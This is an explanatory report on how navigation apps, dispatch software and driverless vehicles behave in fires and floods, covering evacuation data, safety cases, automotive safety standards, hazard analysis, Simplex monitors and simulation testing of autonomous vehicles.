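The best-known case is the Skirball fire, which burned beside the 405 freeway in Los Angeles in December 2017. Police warned drivers about navigation apps, according to KPCC's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017). Slate's *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?* (2017) reports that officials at roadblocks had to turn back cars that the apps had directed there. A city council motion reported by MyNewsLA blamed the mechanism described above, since the data showed no traffic on the evacuated streets.

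Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, worked with the city's transport department to close the dangerous roads on its map. A news report in the AI Incident Database said around 110 road segments were closed on the morning after the police warning. Carrier Management (2017) reported about 150 closures later that day and said Waze was struggling with the speed of the fires. KPCC reported that a closure had to pass several checks before it appeared in the app.

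These accounts come from police officers, a politician and drivers posting on Twitter. They are enough to show that apps sent people towards the fire, because officers at the roadblocks met the cars, but they don't include a count of the drivers.

Floods cause similar trouble. Claims Journal (2018) reported that in September 2018 a driver heading from North Carolina to Florida stalled in high water beside a flooded freeway and told a reporter that "the GPS brought me here". Driverless cars have made the same sort of mistake. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* describes one that entered a flooded road in San Antonio in April 2026.

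*Building Resilient Communities*, Waze's own promotional account, counts about 5,000 closed segments during the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. This is a big improvement on 150 segments, although the fires were also much larger. The closures affected 177,500 drives. Waze also sent shelter locations to 2.5 million drivers and showed 195 evacuation zones, which 17,100 drivers viewed. The account doesn't give the delay before each closure appeared, which matters most to a driver approaching a fire.

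Floods killed 119 people in Kerr County, Texas, in July 2025, and the area flooded again in July 2026, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Maps may have only minutes to show a closure before a road floods. NPR's *Timelapse Shows Texas' Llano River Completely Flood in Just Minutes* (2025) describes a security camera video in which officials block a low crossing just before the river covers it completely, within 10 minutes. If the closure had taken 15 minutes to reach an app, the crossing would already have been underwater. The 2026 floods also destroyed part of a bridge between Uvalde and Eagle Pass, according to KERA's *FM 481 bridge collapse severs key Uvalde–Eagle Pass route* (2026). A missing bridge can lengthen journeys for months, so a routing service eventually has to update its usual travel times as well as respond to sudden closures.

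Fires around Spokane, Washington, forced 65,000 people out of their homes within hours in August 2026, according to KXLY's *Spokane area fires expose evacuation challenges as region grows* (2026). At one point the mayor said nearly half the city's neighbourhoods were under evacuation or at risk, as Neuman and Siegler report in *Washington wildfires destroy homes, force thousands to evacuate* (2026).

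### The evacuation of Pacific Palisades

The Palisades fire has the most detailed record because police logs and vehicle data cover the same hours. The Los Angeles Police Department's *2025 Palisades Fire After-Action Report* (2025) draws on incident logs, radio recordings and interviews. The table shows the report's account alongside the traffic data.

| Time | Los Angeles Police Department | INRIX |
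|---|---|---|
| 10:23 am | First emergency call about the fire | |
| 11:15 am | A sergeant declares a citywide alert | Eastbound Sunset Boulevard has slowed as far as Temescal Canyon Road |
| 11:30 am | A queue on a side road is almost a mile long | |
| 11:45 am | | Speeds on that part of Sunset fall to 8 mph |
| 1:00–1:05 pm | Fire on both sides of Palisades Drive; officers tell drivers to flee on foot | Pacific Coast Highway slows to 12 mph |
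| 1:15 pm | Abandoned cars are catching fire | |
| 3:15 pm | | The western part of Sunset stops reporting data |

According to INRIX, the order to leave on foot came after 3:15 pm, about two hours later than the time the police give. The police time is probably right, because it comes from the officers who gave the order.

The loss of data at 3:15 is itself a problem, because a routing program might receive no data from either a jammed road or an empty one, and it has to treat them in opposite ways. INRIX explains that the cars were moving too slowly for the road to register a speed. The University of Maryland's *UMD Research Sheds Light on Palisades Fire Pileups* says that traffic stopped entirely at that moment.

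None of this suggests that navigation apps caused the gridlock. The area has two main ways out, Sunset Boulevard and Pacific Coast Highway, and thousands of people left at once. Gregory Jordan, who analysed the data at Maryland, concluded that "there just weren't enough ways out". Better routing could have done little about the shortage of exits. Roads were jammed before the evacuation order, according to an Associated Press investigation published by PBS.

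In Altadena, where another fire started the same day, the street grid let people drive out fairly easily, but official warnings came late. Fortune (2025) describes a couple who first heard of the fire from a neighbourhood app and got their first official warning from a bullhorn at around 2:30 am. They left before any text alert arrived, and later downloaded Watch Duty, an app that maps evacuation zones. Drivers in Altadena needed earlier information, whereas those in the Palisades mostly needed more road or an earlier start.

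### Choosing and routing an ambulance

Software can help ambulance dispatchers judge how urgent a call is, which vehicle to send and which route it should take. Choosing a vehicle resembles selfish routing, because the best choice for one patient can be bad for the next.

Suppose a patient in the city centre is 5 minutes from the northern ambulance and 6 from the southern one. Whichever ambulance goes, its district loses cover for half an hour, and a new patient there would wait 11 minutes longer than usual. Judging by past calls, there is a 20% chance of a call in the north during that time and a 2% chance in the south.

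| Ambulance sent | Wait for this patient | Expected extra wait for the next | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 5 minutes | 20% of 11 = 2.2 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| Southern | 6 minutes | 2% of 11 = 0.2 minutes | 6.2 minutes |

Sending the closer ambulance is the worse choice on average. A dispatcher might still send it to a patient in cardiac arrest, for whom a minute matters more than for most callers, so a good program has to weigh urgency as well as time.

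The calculation depends on the forecast of calls. If a fire breaks out in the south and raises the chance of a call there to 30%, sending the southern ambulance works out to 9.3 minutes and the northern one becomes the better choice. A program trained only on ordinary days would keep sending the southern one.

Emergency calls can also give a misleading picture of who needs help. During the Palisades fire, dispatchers received more than 160 requests for help with evacuation. The Los Angeles Police Department found that many were about people who had already left but whose relatives couldn't reach them because mobile networks were down or overloaded. Human dispatchers had this problem, and automation would not have removed it, because a program that sent crews wherever the most calls came from could also have sent them to empty houses.

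The usual travel times were also wrong. Police cars usually need more than 20 minutes to reach the Palisades from their station, but some took nearly 40 that day. Ambulance travel times are also hard to predict, because most of a routing program's speed data may come from ordinary cars. An ambulance with its siren on can often pass a queue on a wide road, but not on a narrow one full of abandoned cars. It may also have permission to use a road closed to everyone else. The map therefore needs to record who is allowed to use a closed road and whether it is physically passable.

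### Closure feeds, roadblocks and staged departures

Authorities can report road closures directly to navigation companies instead of waiting for the companies to detect them from slow-moving phones. In San Antonio, for example, official data on flooded crossings goes to Waze and is also used by Google Maps, according to the San Antonio River Authority's *Expanding our SAFE Mission with New WAZE Partnership*. Texas also has its own app, which road crews update, according to TxDOT's *Download the new DriveTexas app*.

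A feed of this kind fixes the empty-road error, but only for closures that someone has entered. Checking each report takes time, but without checks, a mistaken or hoax report could mark a good escape route as closed. Someone also has to delete each closure when the road reopens, and drivers have to receive the updates. On the first day, fire destroyed radio and mobile phone sites serving the Palisades, and a phone without a connection may keep showing a route it downloaded earlier.

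The most dependable way for people to override a navigation app is to have police block the road, because drivers can see a police car in front of them whatever their phones recommend. In 2017, Los Angeles police posted officers at key junctions to stop drivers from heading into the fires, CBS News reported. In July 2026, Texas state troopers blocked unsafe bridges, according to Transport Topics.

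However, there are never enough officers to cover every road. In the Palisades, commanders asked for motorcycle officers, who could have got through the traffic, but a presidential visit nearby kept them all busy. Officers at the main junctions were overwhelmed, partly because nobody had set aside roads for evacuation.

Responsibility for evacuation decisions also has to be clear. A review published by Los Angeles County (2025) found that the county's evacuation policies were outdated and contradictory, and didn't clearly state who was responsible for issuing orders. The fire agencies used a system that mapped the area into evacuation zones, but nobody had introduced the police to it. A closure feed can't resolve a disagreement between agencies about which roads are closed.

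Staged evacuation limits the number of cars on the road at once instead of changing their routes. Suppose a suburb has one exit road that carries 1,000 cars an hour, 3,000 cars need to leave, and the fire will arrive in 90 minutes. Only 1,500 can get out in time, whatever order they leave in. Staging lets the 1,500 closest to the fire go first and keeps the road clear enough for fire engines. If the warning came an hour earlier, another 1,000 cars could get out. Los Angeles County has since adopted a version of staging in which people in neighbouring zones get a warning when one zone gets an evacuation order.

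Staged evacuation depends on people waiting their turn, and many won't if they can see flames. They may be right not to wait. One resident told the Associated Press that casualties stayed low partly because people acted on their own. The fire can also spread faster than the plan allows for. Community feedback quoted by INRIX describes evacuation decisions in the Palisades that reached the public only after the fire had affected another zone.

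A staged evacuation could also coordinate routes, sending some cars east and others south even when one way is slightly quicker. In the Braess example, the planner's best route was 22.5 minutes slower for most drivers than the one they would have chosen. Commuters may accept that delay, if they notice it. In a fire, the company or official who assigns the slower road has to be confident that it will still be open when the cars get there.

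## Safety cases and hazard analysis

Traffic models and proofs about warehouse robots each cover one part of a system. To run a heavy truck on a Texas freeway with nobody in the cab, a company has to judge whether the whole system is safe, including the brakes, the software, the maintenance crew and the plan for a breakdown. Driverless truck companies explain that judgement in a safety case, as the nuclear, aviation and rail industries did before them.

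### From one claim to several hundred

A safety case starts with a claim that somebody could dispute, such as that a truck can pull over safely after a tyre bursts. An argument breaks the claim into smaller ones and shows why it follows from them. Evidence such as test results supports the smallest claims, and assumptions are the conditions under which the rest of the case holds.

The tyre claim might rest on three smaller ones: the software detects the burst, the truck can still steer and brake, and it can find somewhere to stop. Track tests could support the first two, and a map of stopping places could support the third. The argument would also assume that no broken-down car is already on the shoulder, and it could fail if one is, even with good evidence about tyres.

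The truck operator Aurora has published the upper levels of its safety case framework. The top claim is that its vehicles "are acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Five claims support it: the vehicle is safe in normal operation (239), it is safe when something breaks (45), the company finds and fixes safety problems (57), the vehicle copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events (79), and the company is trustworthy (40). The numbers in parentheses are the claims under each heading, 460 in all, as given in slides by Aurora (2024).

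Aurora selects claims from its safety case framework for each use. Aurora (2022) counted about 200 claims for driving with a human operator behind the wheel and almost 500 without one. Removing the operator eliminates the claims about operator training but adds many others. Aurora assigns each claim to a team that must produce the evidence for it. A board of senior leaders then approves the safety case, rejects it or attaches restrictions. Aurora based its decision to launch in April 2025 on this process, according to its *Guiding the Industry*.

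A safety case assumes that the vehicle stays within its operating limits. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) sets a limit of 25 mph for sustained wind at launch and rules out icy roads. The company also tracks indicators such as the rate of hard braking. A single hard stop may have prevented a crash, but a rising rate suggests that something has changed and that part of the safety case may no longer hold.

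The same report describes how Aurora recreated fatal crashes that involved heavy trucks on its Dallas–Houston route from 2018 to 2022. In 29 of them, Aurora's system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, and in simulation it avoided all 29. This supports the claim that the software avoids some of the worst mistakes human truckers make, but not a claim about mistakes that only software makes, because crashes caused by human drivers don't include them.

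### What the four main standards ask

Suppose a driverless truck hits a person lying in the road at night. The camera may have lost power, or it may have worked properly while the software mistook the person for a shadow. The main standards for road vehicles treat these two kinds of failure separately.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by component failures or programming errors. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), engineers following the standard rate each hazard and then produce evidence, down to tests of individual pieces of software.

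ISO 21448 covers cases in which every part works as designed and the vehicle still acts unsafely. The causes it covers include gaps in the specification as well as poor performance (ISO, 2022). Waymo's closed-ramp incidents were failures of this sort if the software did rank other freeway hazards higher.

Engineers who use ISO 21448 sort situations by whether they know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. Aurora treats ice as known and unsafe, so its trucks stay off icy roads. An oversized load such as a wind turbine blade would be unknown and unsafe if no developer had thought of it. The company's example of an unknown but safe situation is an unforeseen helicopter landing on the highway. Engineers aim to shrink the unknown and unsafe group, but nobody can measure how large it still is.

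ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to machine learning, where a weakness may come from the training data. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that engineers should derive requirements from sources that include a definition of the inputs the system will encounter and the weaknesses that appear in operation. Aurora had never observed a person lying in a traffic lane on a public road, so it staged such scenes on a test track to collect data.

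UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers the whole safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision, but it doesn't prescribe a design. The third edition added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the standard as a framework for evidence-based arguments, including ones about how the vehicle falls back when something fails.

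These standards may connect most weakly where safety requirements for the whole vehicle have to be turned into requirements for its machine-learned components. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already converted an acceptable level of risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. This is very hard because most missed pedestrians are harmless, either because they are on the pavement or because another sensor detects them, so a limit on fatal crashes doesn't translate directly into a limit on misses. The paper discusses cars whose driver must take over on request, but the problem seems at least as serious when there is no driver.

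*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for language models. It cites the models' slow responses and the few short sections in ISO/PAS 8800 on aligning a model with human values. Both standards are due for revision.

### Rating hazards in a delivery depot

ISO 26262 rates a hazard on three scales. Severity runs from 1 to 3, where 3 means life-threatening injuries. Exposure runs from 1 to 4 and measures how often people are in a situation where the failure could hurt them. Controllability runs from 1 to 3, where 3 means that fewer than 90% of those involved could avoid the harm. The standard combines the three ratings in a table, but adding them gives the same result. A total of 10 is level D, the strictest, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. A total of 6 or below is rated QM, meaning that ordinary quality management is enough.

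A van that could kill someone (severity 3) operates in a yard where people walk all day (exposure 4), and about 95% of them could jump aside in time (controllability 2). These scores add up to 9, which gives a rating of C. If a fence cuts exposure to 1, the total falls to 6 and the rating to QM, without any change to the van.

*Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) applies this method to a depot where driverless delivery vans move between parking, washing, charging and loading. Cameras and lidar around the depot track everything that moves. A central computer manages the fleet and sends each van a path ten times a second, which is much tighter control than robotaxi fleet managers have. Each van also has its own radar, camera and emergency braking.

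The study lists eight hazards. The van's obstacle detection or brakes can fail, or the van can accelerate by itself. The radio link can drop out completely or intermittently. The depot's sensors can fail, its software can predict movements wrongly, and the emergency stop can be unavailable. The study derives six safety goals from these hazards.

| Safety goal | Under 10 mph, people kept out | 10–25 mph, people kept out | 10–25 mph, people walk freely | Who is responsible |
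|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van detects obstacles by itself | QM | QM | B | Van |
| Brakes survive any single failure | QM | QM | B | Van |
| Speed and acceleration stay within limits | A | A | C | Van |
| Radio link is reliable and monitored | QM | QM | A | Both |
| Depot sensors detect obstacles | QM | A | C | Depot equipment |
| Emergency stop is always available | QM | A | C | Depot equipment |

The van handles the tasks it can do alone, and the depot equipment handles those that need a view of the whole site. Pandey and colleagues conclude that a depot should start with slow vans and restricted access, and only later raise the speed or let people in. That seems right, and it shows that the method is good at finding where simple precautions are enough.

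The ratings themselves deserve less confidence. The study doesn't give the three scores behind each one, so nobody can recompute them. It gives the brakes only a B on the grounds that the van's automatic emergency braking makes the hazard more controllable, but emergency braking can't help when the brakes have failed. The low ratings in the first two columns also depend on keeping people out, yet none of the six goals requires a working fence or gate. The results also omit a fourth combination, slow vans among people who walk freely.

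The study also contains an arithmetic error. The van stops if the radio link is silent for more than three seconds. The study justifies this limit on the grounds that a van at 15 mph covers 10 metres in that time, which is the range of its own sensors. It would cover about 20 metres. To stop within 10 metres of losing contact, the van could wait only about 0.9 seconds before braking at 6 m/s². The van's own emergency braking still works in the meantime, so the error doesn't make a crash certain, but it does remove the stated reason for choosing three seconds.

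All eight listed hazards end in a collision with a pedestrian, so the analysis does not rate the risk of a van stopping across the gate while a fire engine is trying to get in. For emergencies, this is the most important omission from the list.

### Four ways a fleet manager can give an unsafe command

Blocking is easier to find with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT that starts from harm rather than from broken parts. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, which suits fleet managers well. ISO/PAS 8800 covers how AI outside a vehicle affects it but, according to ISO (2024), leaves the development of that AI to other guidance. It therefore largely excludes a fleet manager in a data centre.

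The analyst first lists the losses to avoid, such as an injury or a delayed ambulance, and then draws the control loop. In a robotaxi fleet, for example, the fleet manager sends commands to the cars, which report their positions and condition. Police or road authorities report closures. The fleet manager uses these reports to maintain a model of where the cars are and which roads are open, and it bases its next commands on that model.

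The analyst then considers four ways each command could be unsafe. The table shows these for two commands, with invented examples.

| How the command is unsafe | "Keep out of this area" | "Stop where you are" |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | Police close a street near a fire, but the fleet manager never bars cars from it | A car's sensors are failing, but it gets no order to stop |
| It does harm | The fleet manager bars the only road leading away from the fire | Ten cars stop in the lane that fire engines need |
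| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The order arrives after the cars have passed the roadblock | A car stops before it has cleared a junction |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The order expires after an hour, but the fire is still burning | Cars stay parked after the police have asked for them to move |

In each of these cases, every part could be working. The next step is to look for causes, usually in the fleet manager's model or in the reports it receives. The model may show a street as open because nobody has entered the closure, or place a car where it was five minutes ago because the mobile network is overloaded.

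Each cause leads to a design rule. One such rule might be that a car must clear a junction before obeying an order to stop, unless it is about to hit something. The fleet manager can't apply that rule to cars it has lost contact with, so the rule must be in each car's own software. An analysis of individual components would probably have missed this.

STPA doesn't estimate how often any of this will happen, and it finds only what the analysts think of, but it does give engineers a list of things to watch in operation. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that derived runtime monitors from STPA, and other work that derived them from the claims in a safety case. The paper's own example is a pedestrian at a crosswalk. A car can't measure how likely it is to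 miss a pedestrian, because it has no record of the ones it missed, so engineers need substitutes such as the weather, the speed or a model's estimate of its own uncertainty. Engineers have to test how well software can recognise unfamiliar inputs.

### A simple backup for a complicated planner

The Simplex design uses a runtime monitor to avoid having to verify a learned planner. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, introduced it for control systems. In a driverless car, a complicated, unverified planner does the driving, with a backup controller that is simple enough to verify and might only brake in a straight line. The monitor checks each of the planner's moves and switches to the backup before the car reaches a state from which the backup could no longer keep it safe.

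The stopping distance determines the switching point. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph), the monitor and brakes take 0.5 seconds to react, and the car then slows at 6 m/s².

- During the reaction time it covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres.
- While braking it covers 15² ÷ (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres.
- Together that is 26.25 metres.

The monitor must switch at least 26.25 metres before a stationary obstacle. On a wet road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², the distance rises to 45 metres. A monitor set for dry roads would switch nearly 19 metres too late, even though its proof was correct.

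The safety argument works one step at a time. If the car can stop in time now, the monitor allows the planner's next move only if the car could still stop in time afterwards. Otherwise, the backup brakes immediately, while the car can still stop in time. Within this limit, the planner can choose any move, however unusual. The learned warehouse planners that pass their moves to an action dependency graph rely on the same idea, as do the fixed rules in Aurora's driving software, such as stopping at red lights.

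A monitor can also check a single rule without taking over the driving. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a monitor that checked the distance between a robot and a person in a simulated warehouse. They still conclude that assurance of autonomous systems as a whole "remains unresolved".

### What Synergistic Simplex adds

In traffic, this design's backup brakes too often. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to fix this in *Synergistic Simplex* while keeping the proof. They start from Perception Simplex, an earlier version for obstacle detection whose backup uses lidar and geometry instead of machine learning. The lidar method is certain to detect any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance, so a low object may be detectable only close up.

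If the method can guarantee detection of a certain box only within 20 metres, a car with the reaction time and dry-road braking above has a maximum safe speed of about 12.8 m/s, or 29 mph. The earlier version also doesn't distinguish between lanes, so it may stop the car for a vehicle parked beside its path.

The new design lets the two layers exchange information. When the monitor rejects a plan, it first sends the planner the reason and requests another, and brakes only if the second plan fails too. The backup may also use the lane markings detected by the learned system, so it can brake for an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane but only ease off the throttle for one in the next lane.

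Safety standards normally forbid a verified layer from relying on unverified learned components. Bansal and colleagues allow it if the learned component neither feeds into the obstacle detection that the verified layer is checking nor depends on it. If both detectors relied on the same early processing step, one fault there could cause both to fail at once.

The lane information was tested in a simulator by making the planner miss a parked obstacle, with ten runs for each design. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the planner alone crashed every time, while both Simplex designs stopped every time. When the obstacle was close to the lane but not in it, no design crashed, but the older Simplex design finished the route in only one of ten runs, compared with seven for the new one. In a separate test of replanning, in a different simulator, the car got past the obstacle and finished 29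 of 39 runs. Lane information and replanning have not yet run together in one vehicle.

This is a gain, since a car that stops for no reason is a hazard in traffic. But the new design does worse than the old one if lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Bansal and colleagues' formulas show that this extra risk can be large, although they call it marginal. Suppose the lane fault alone causes an accident 20% of the time, the obstacle fault does so 90% of the time without a working backup, and the lane fault makes the backup fail half the time. The chance of an accident is then 92% with no backup, 20% with the older design and 1 − (0.8 × 0.55) = 56% with the new one.

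How much that matters depends on how often the two functions fail at once. Bansal and colleagues treat them as independent because neither uses the other's output. However, both use the same cameras and lidar, and in the simulated car both came from the same learned model. Smoke could easily degrade them together, causing a common-cause failure.

The guarantee also depends on the sensors working and on obstacles standing still or moving away, so it does not cover a person running across the street.

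### When the backup is the hazard

The proof also assumes that the backup can always take a safe action. In these designs that action is braking, and "safe" means the car doesn't hit anything. The driverless car that blocked an ambulance near the Austin shooting would have counted as safe under this definition.

An engineer could change the definition so that a safe car must also leave room for emergency vehicles. On a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, braking would then no longer count as safe, and the car might have no safe action left. The theorem would still be true, but it would not apply to that street. The proof would cover the street again only if the monitor acted much earlier, keeping the car out unless the car was guaranteed to be able to drive out again.

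A better backup could drive somewhere harmless before stopping. Aurora has marked "preferred pullover" places on roads beside the highway, and its trucks try to reach one of them rather than stop on the shoulder. In the example above, the car needs 26.25 metres to stop. If the nearest pullover place were 400 metres away, the backup would have to steer, watch for other traffic and keep driving for about 27 seconds, possibly with a failing sensor. It would need many of the abilities of the planner it replaces, and it would be much harder to verify.

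A simple backup is easy to verify but sometimes stops the car in a terrible place, while a more capable one is harder to verify. I can see no way to avoid this trade-off within the vehicle's own software. A reasonable compromise is to use the capable backup first, and plain braking if that fails. Some cars will still stop where they shouldn't, so somebody has to be able to move them.

### Who checks the argument

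One objection to safety cases is that companies write their own. The company chooses the claims, gathers the evidence and decides how much is enough, and at Aurora the board that gives final approval is made up of company leaders. A team that has spent years on a truck will have trouble noticing a claim it left out. Even researchers with nothing to sell can easily make this mistake, as in the depot study, which left blocking off its list.

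UL 4600 only partly addresses this. It requires an independent assessor, but according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the assessor may be an employee of the company. Philip Koopman, a main contributor to the standard, encourages companies to use an outside firm. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts on the development team do the technical assessment.

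The company has to write the safety case itself, because only it knows the design and has the test data. Outsiders can still challenge the case, because the argument is written down. Some companies now invite this scrutiny. Torc, another truck developer, says it has a third party assess its arguments and evidence. In 2024 Aurora had the testing company TÜV SÜD audit how it manages safety, although the audit did not cover how well its trucks drive.

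In a 2026 review, Edge Case, a safety engineering firm, spent three months on Aurora's safety case. It examined the structure of the whole case, chose for itself which claims to check, and found the case well structured and backed by evidence. Aurora hired the firm, and Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, though Edge Case says he has no influence on its reports.

Sampling has limits too. If 10 of 460 claims had poor evidence, reviewers who checked 50 at random would have a 31% chance of missing all ten. Experienced reviewers would do better by choosing the riskiest claims, but no sample of existing claims can reveal one that is missing. Reviewing the structure of the safety case is a better way to find missing claims, but the reviewer still has to think of what is missing, such as a claim about ambulances.

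Outsiders have much less information than Edge Case did. The public version of Aurora's framework dates from January 2023 and contains claims without the evidence. The company has since launched a second generation of driverless trucks (FleetOwner, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*, 2026).

According to UL Standards & Engagement, a US bill called the BUILD America 250 Act would require manufacturers of automated trucks to make a safety case showing that the truck is at least as safe as one without the technology. UL Standards & Engagement has an interest in the outcome because it publishes UL 4600. Such a law would do the most good if the regulator could read the evidence and reject incomplete cases.

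## Simulation, track tests and tests with unusual inputs

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from scenario tests. A scenario is a short traffic situation that engineers can repeat and vary, such as a car cutting in front of a driverless truck. Engineers run most scenarios in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody, and a smaller number on a closed track with real brakes and sensors. There are far too many possible situations to test them all.

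### Ten million combinations

Suppose ten conditions matter when a car cuts in front of a truck, such as the truck's speed, the gap, the light and the rain, and each has five possible values. That makes 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million. If each takes a minute to simulate, 1,000 computers would need about a week. A test track that can do 50 runs a day would need more than 500 years. With two more conditions like these, the simulations would take nearly six months.

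One shortcut is to test every pair of values instead of every full combination. Ten conditions with five values each give 1,125 pairs, because there are 45 ways to choose two conditions and 25 pairs of values for each. A single test covers 45 pairs, and about 50 well-chosen tests can cover them all. This finds faults that two conditions, such as heavy rain and darkness, reliably cause together, but it can miss faults that need three. The ten conditions have 15,000 three-way combinations, and 50 tests cover at most 6,000 of them. This gap is serious in emergencies, when a car may meet smoke, flashing lights and an officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road all at once.

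A single pass also proves little if the outcome varies from run to run. A car that passes 20 track runs out of 20 could still have a failure rate as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

Even a perfect score on a list of scenarios doesn't give a crash rate. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes a traffic simulator for testing driverless cars, explains that preset scenarios don't reflect how often each situation occurs on the road. A truck might fail one scenario in 100, but that failure matters much less if the scenario comes up once in a billion miles than if it comes up every day.

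### Sampling the dangerous cases more often

Engineers can estimate a crash rate by simulating ordinary traffic and counting the crashes, but this is slow because crashes are rare. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the chance of a crash in each time step at between one in a billion and one in a million. Estimating the rate to within about 10% either way takes about 100 crashes, which would require between 100 million and 100 billion steps.

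Importance sampling makes dangerous cases more common in simulation, then corrects the results to account for this. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in one of every 10,000 encounters with another car, and the truck crashes in 1% of those cut-ins and never otherwise. The true rate is one crash per million encounters. Suppose engineers then change the simulator so that half of all encounters are dangerous cut-ins.

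- In 20,000 encounters there are about 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes.
- Cut-ins are 5,000 times as common as in real traffic, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash.
- The corrected total is 0.02 crashes in 20,000 encounters, or one per million, as before.

Without the change, seeing 100 crashes would have taken 100 million encounters. Simply choosing difficult test routes can reveal faults, but it lacks the correction and so makes the crash rate look higher than it is.

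Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a two-part testing scheme from the University of Michigan in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. They compare the first part to a driving test, in which the car has to handle preset scenarios, such as a cut-in, at several levels of risk. The second part uses importance sampling, so the car drives in simulated traffic that behaves dangerously more often than real traffic does. An outside tester can run both parts without knowing how the driving software works, which would help a regulator that doesn't want to rely on the company's own evidence.

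The resulting crash rate is only as accurate as the traffic model. If dangerous cut-ins actually happen three times in 10,000 encounters, the estimate in the example is too low by a factor of three. Importance sampling is a good way to measure known kinds of danger and to find new combinations of them, but it can't find a danger missing from the model, such as a fire hose lying across the road.

Liu and colleagues also warn against testing only strange situations. They cite research in which more than 90% of driverless-car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This finding is a good reason to test ordinary driving thoroughly, but it is less relevant to emergencies, where the harm may be an obstruction rather than a crash.

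### Traffic that can't react

The easiest way to fill a simulator with traffic is to replay a recording from a real road. However, the recorded vehicles don't react when the tested car does something the original car didn't. If the tested car brakes earlier, for example, the recorded car behind drives into it.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, rebuilt recorded street scenes in a simulator and ran four driving programs through 656 test drives, once with replayed traffic and once with vehicles that could brake for the car being tested. With replayed traffic, 39–47% of drives ended in a collision. Most of these collisions weren't the tested car's fault, and nearly all of those were rear-end collisions.

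| Who was at fault | Drives with a collision, replayed traffic | Drives with a collision, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle | 195 | 9 |
| The tested car | 113 | 139 |

The drop from 195 to 9 is strong evidence that replay counts crashes caused by the simulator against the driving software. According to the study's summary, replay also undercounts crashes that are the tested car's fault, but the rise from 113 to 139 could be due to chance. Under the rule for assigning fault, a stationary car is never at fault, even if it is a driverless car that stopped for no reason in a fast lane.

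Simulated traffic that reacts to the tested car can still be unrealistic. Li and colleagues did not test whether their simulated vehicles react as real drivers do. If simulated drivers always brake in time, the test will miss the mistakes of a car that cuts people off. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) compares several learned traffic models and finds that those that best imitate recorded driving don't always react best when the tested car drives differently from the recording.

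Baidu's simulator could produce unrealistic tests of emergencies. According to *Apollo World* (2026), the simulator's training penalises simulated road users for colliding, and a separate check looks for responses in which they would hit something or leave the drivable area. If a response fails, a conventional planner tries to find a better one. This makes sense for everyday traffic, but people escaping a fire do hit things and drive over pavements. Engineers can switch the planner off, and probably should when simulating an evacuation.

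### Can the simulated cameras be trusted?

A simulator also has to produce what the car's cameras and lidar would detect. Li and colleagues' simulator generates new views from recorded ones, and these views get worse as the tested car moves away from the recorded path. The simulator therefore labels each moment as trusted or not. For the driving program UniAD, a moment is trusted if the car is within 3 metres of the recorded path and 10 degrees of the recorded direction.

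With reactive traffic, 64% of the collisions that were the tested car's fault happened in trusted moments. In the rest, about 50 collisions, poor images may have misled the software. The trusted label is useful, and other simulators should have one, but it only compares simulated images away from the path with simulated images on it. On the path, UniAD's score for detecting objects was 0.38 with real images and 0.27 with simulated ones, so even a trusted moment is harder for the software than the real street.

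Similarly, *RECAST* (2026) found that the same driving program got different results depending on how the simulator drew the car it had to avoid, even though that car's movements were controlled in the same way each time. An engineer would therefore want to repeat a simulated failure on a track before treating it as a fault in the driving software, and should also repeat some of the simulated passes.

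### Simulators that generate floods and tornadoes

Older simulators work like video games, with scenes that artists and programmers build by hand. The newest ones are world models, neural networks that learn from video how a scene changes and then generate new scenes. Their developers say these models will help with the events that road recordings lack.

Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind. Engineers can request a scene in plain words, and the model generates matching camera and lidar data. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a fire, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. The company says its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement contained no benchmark results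 or independent evaluation.

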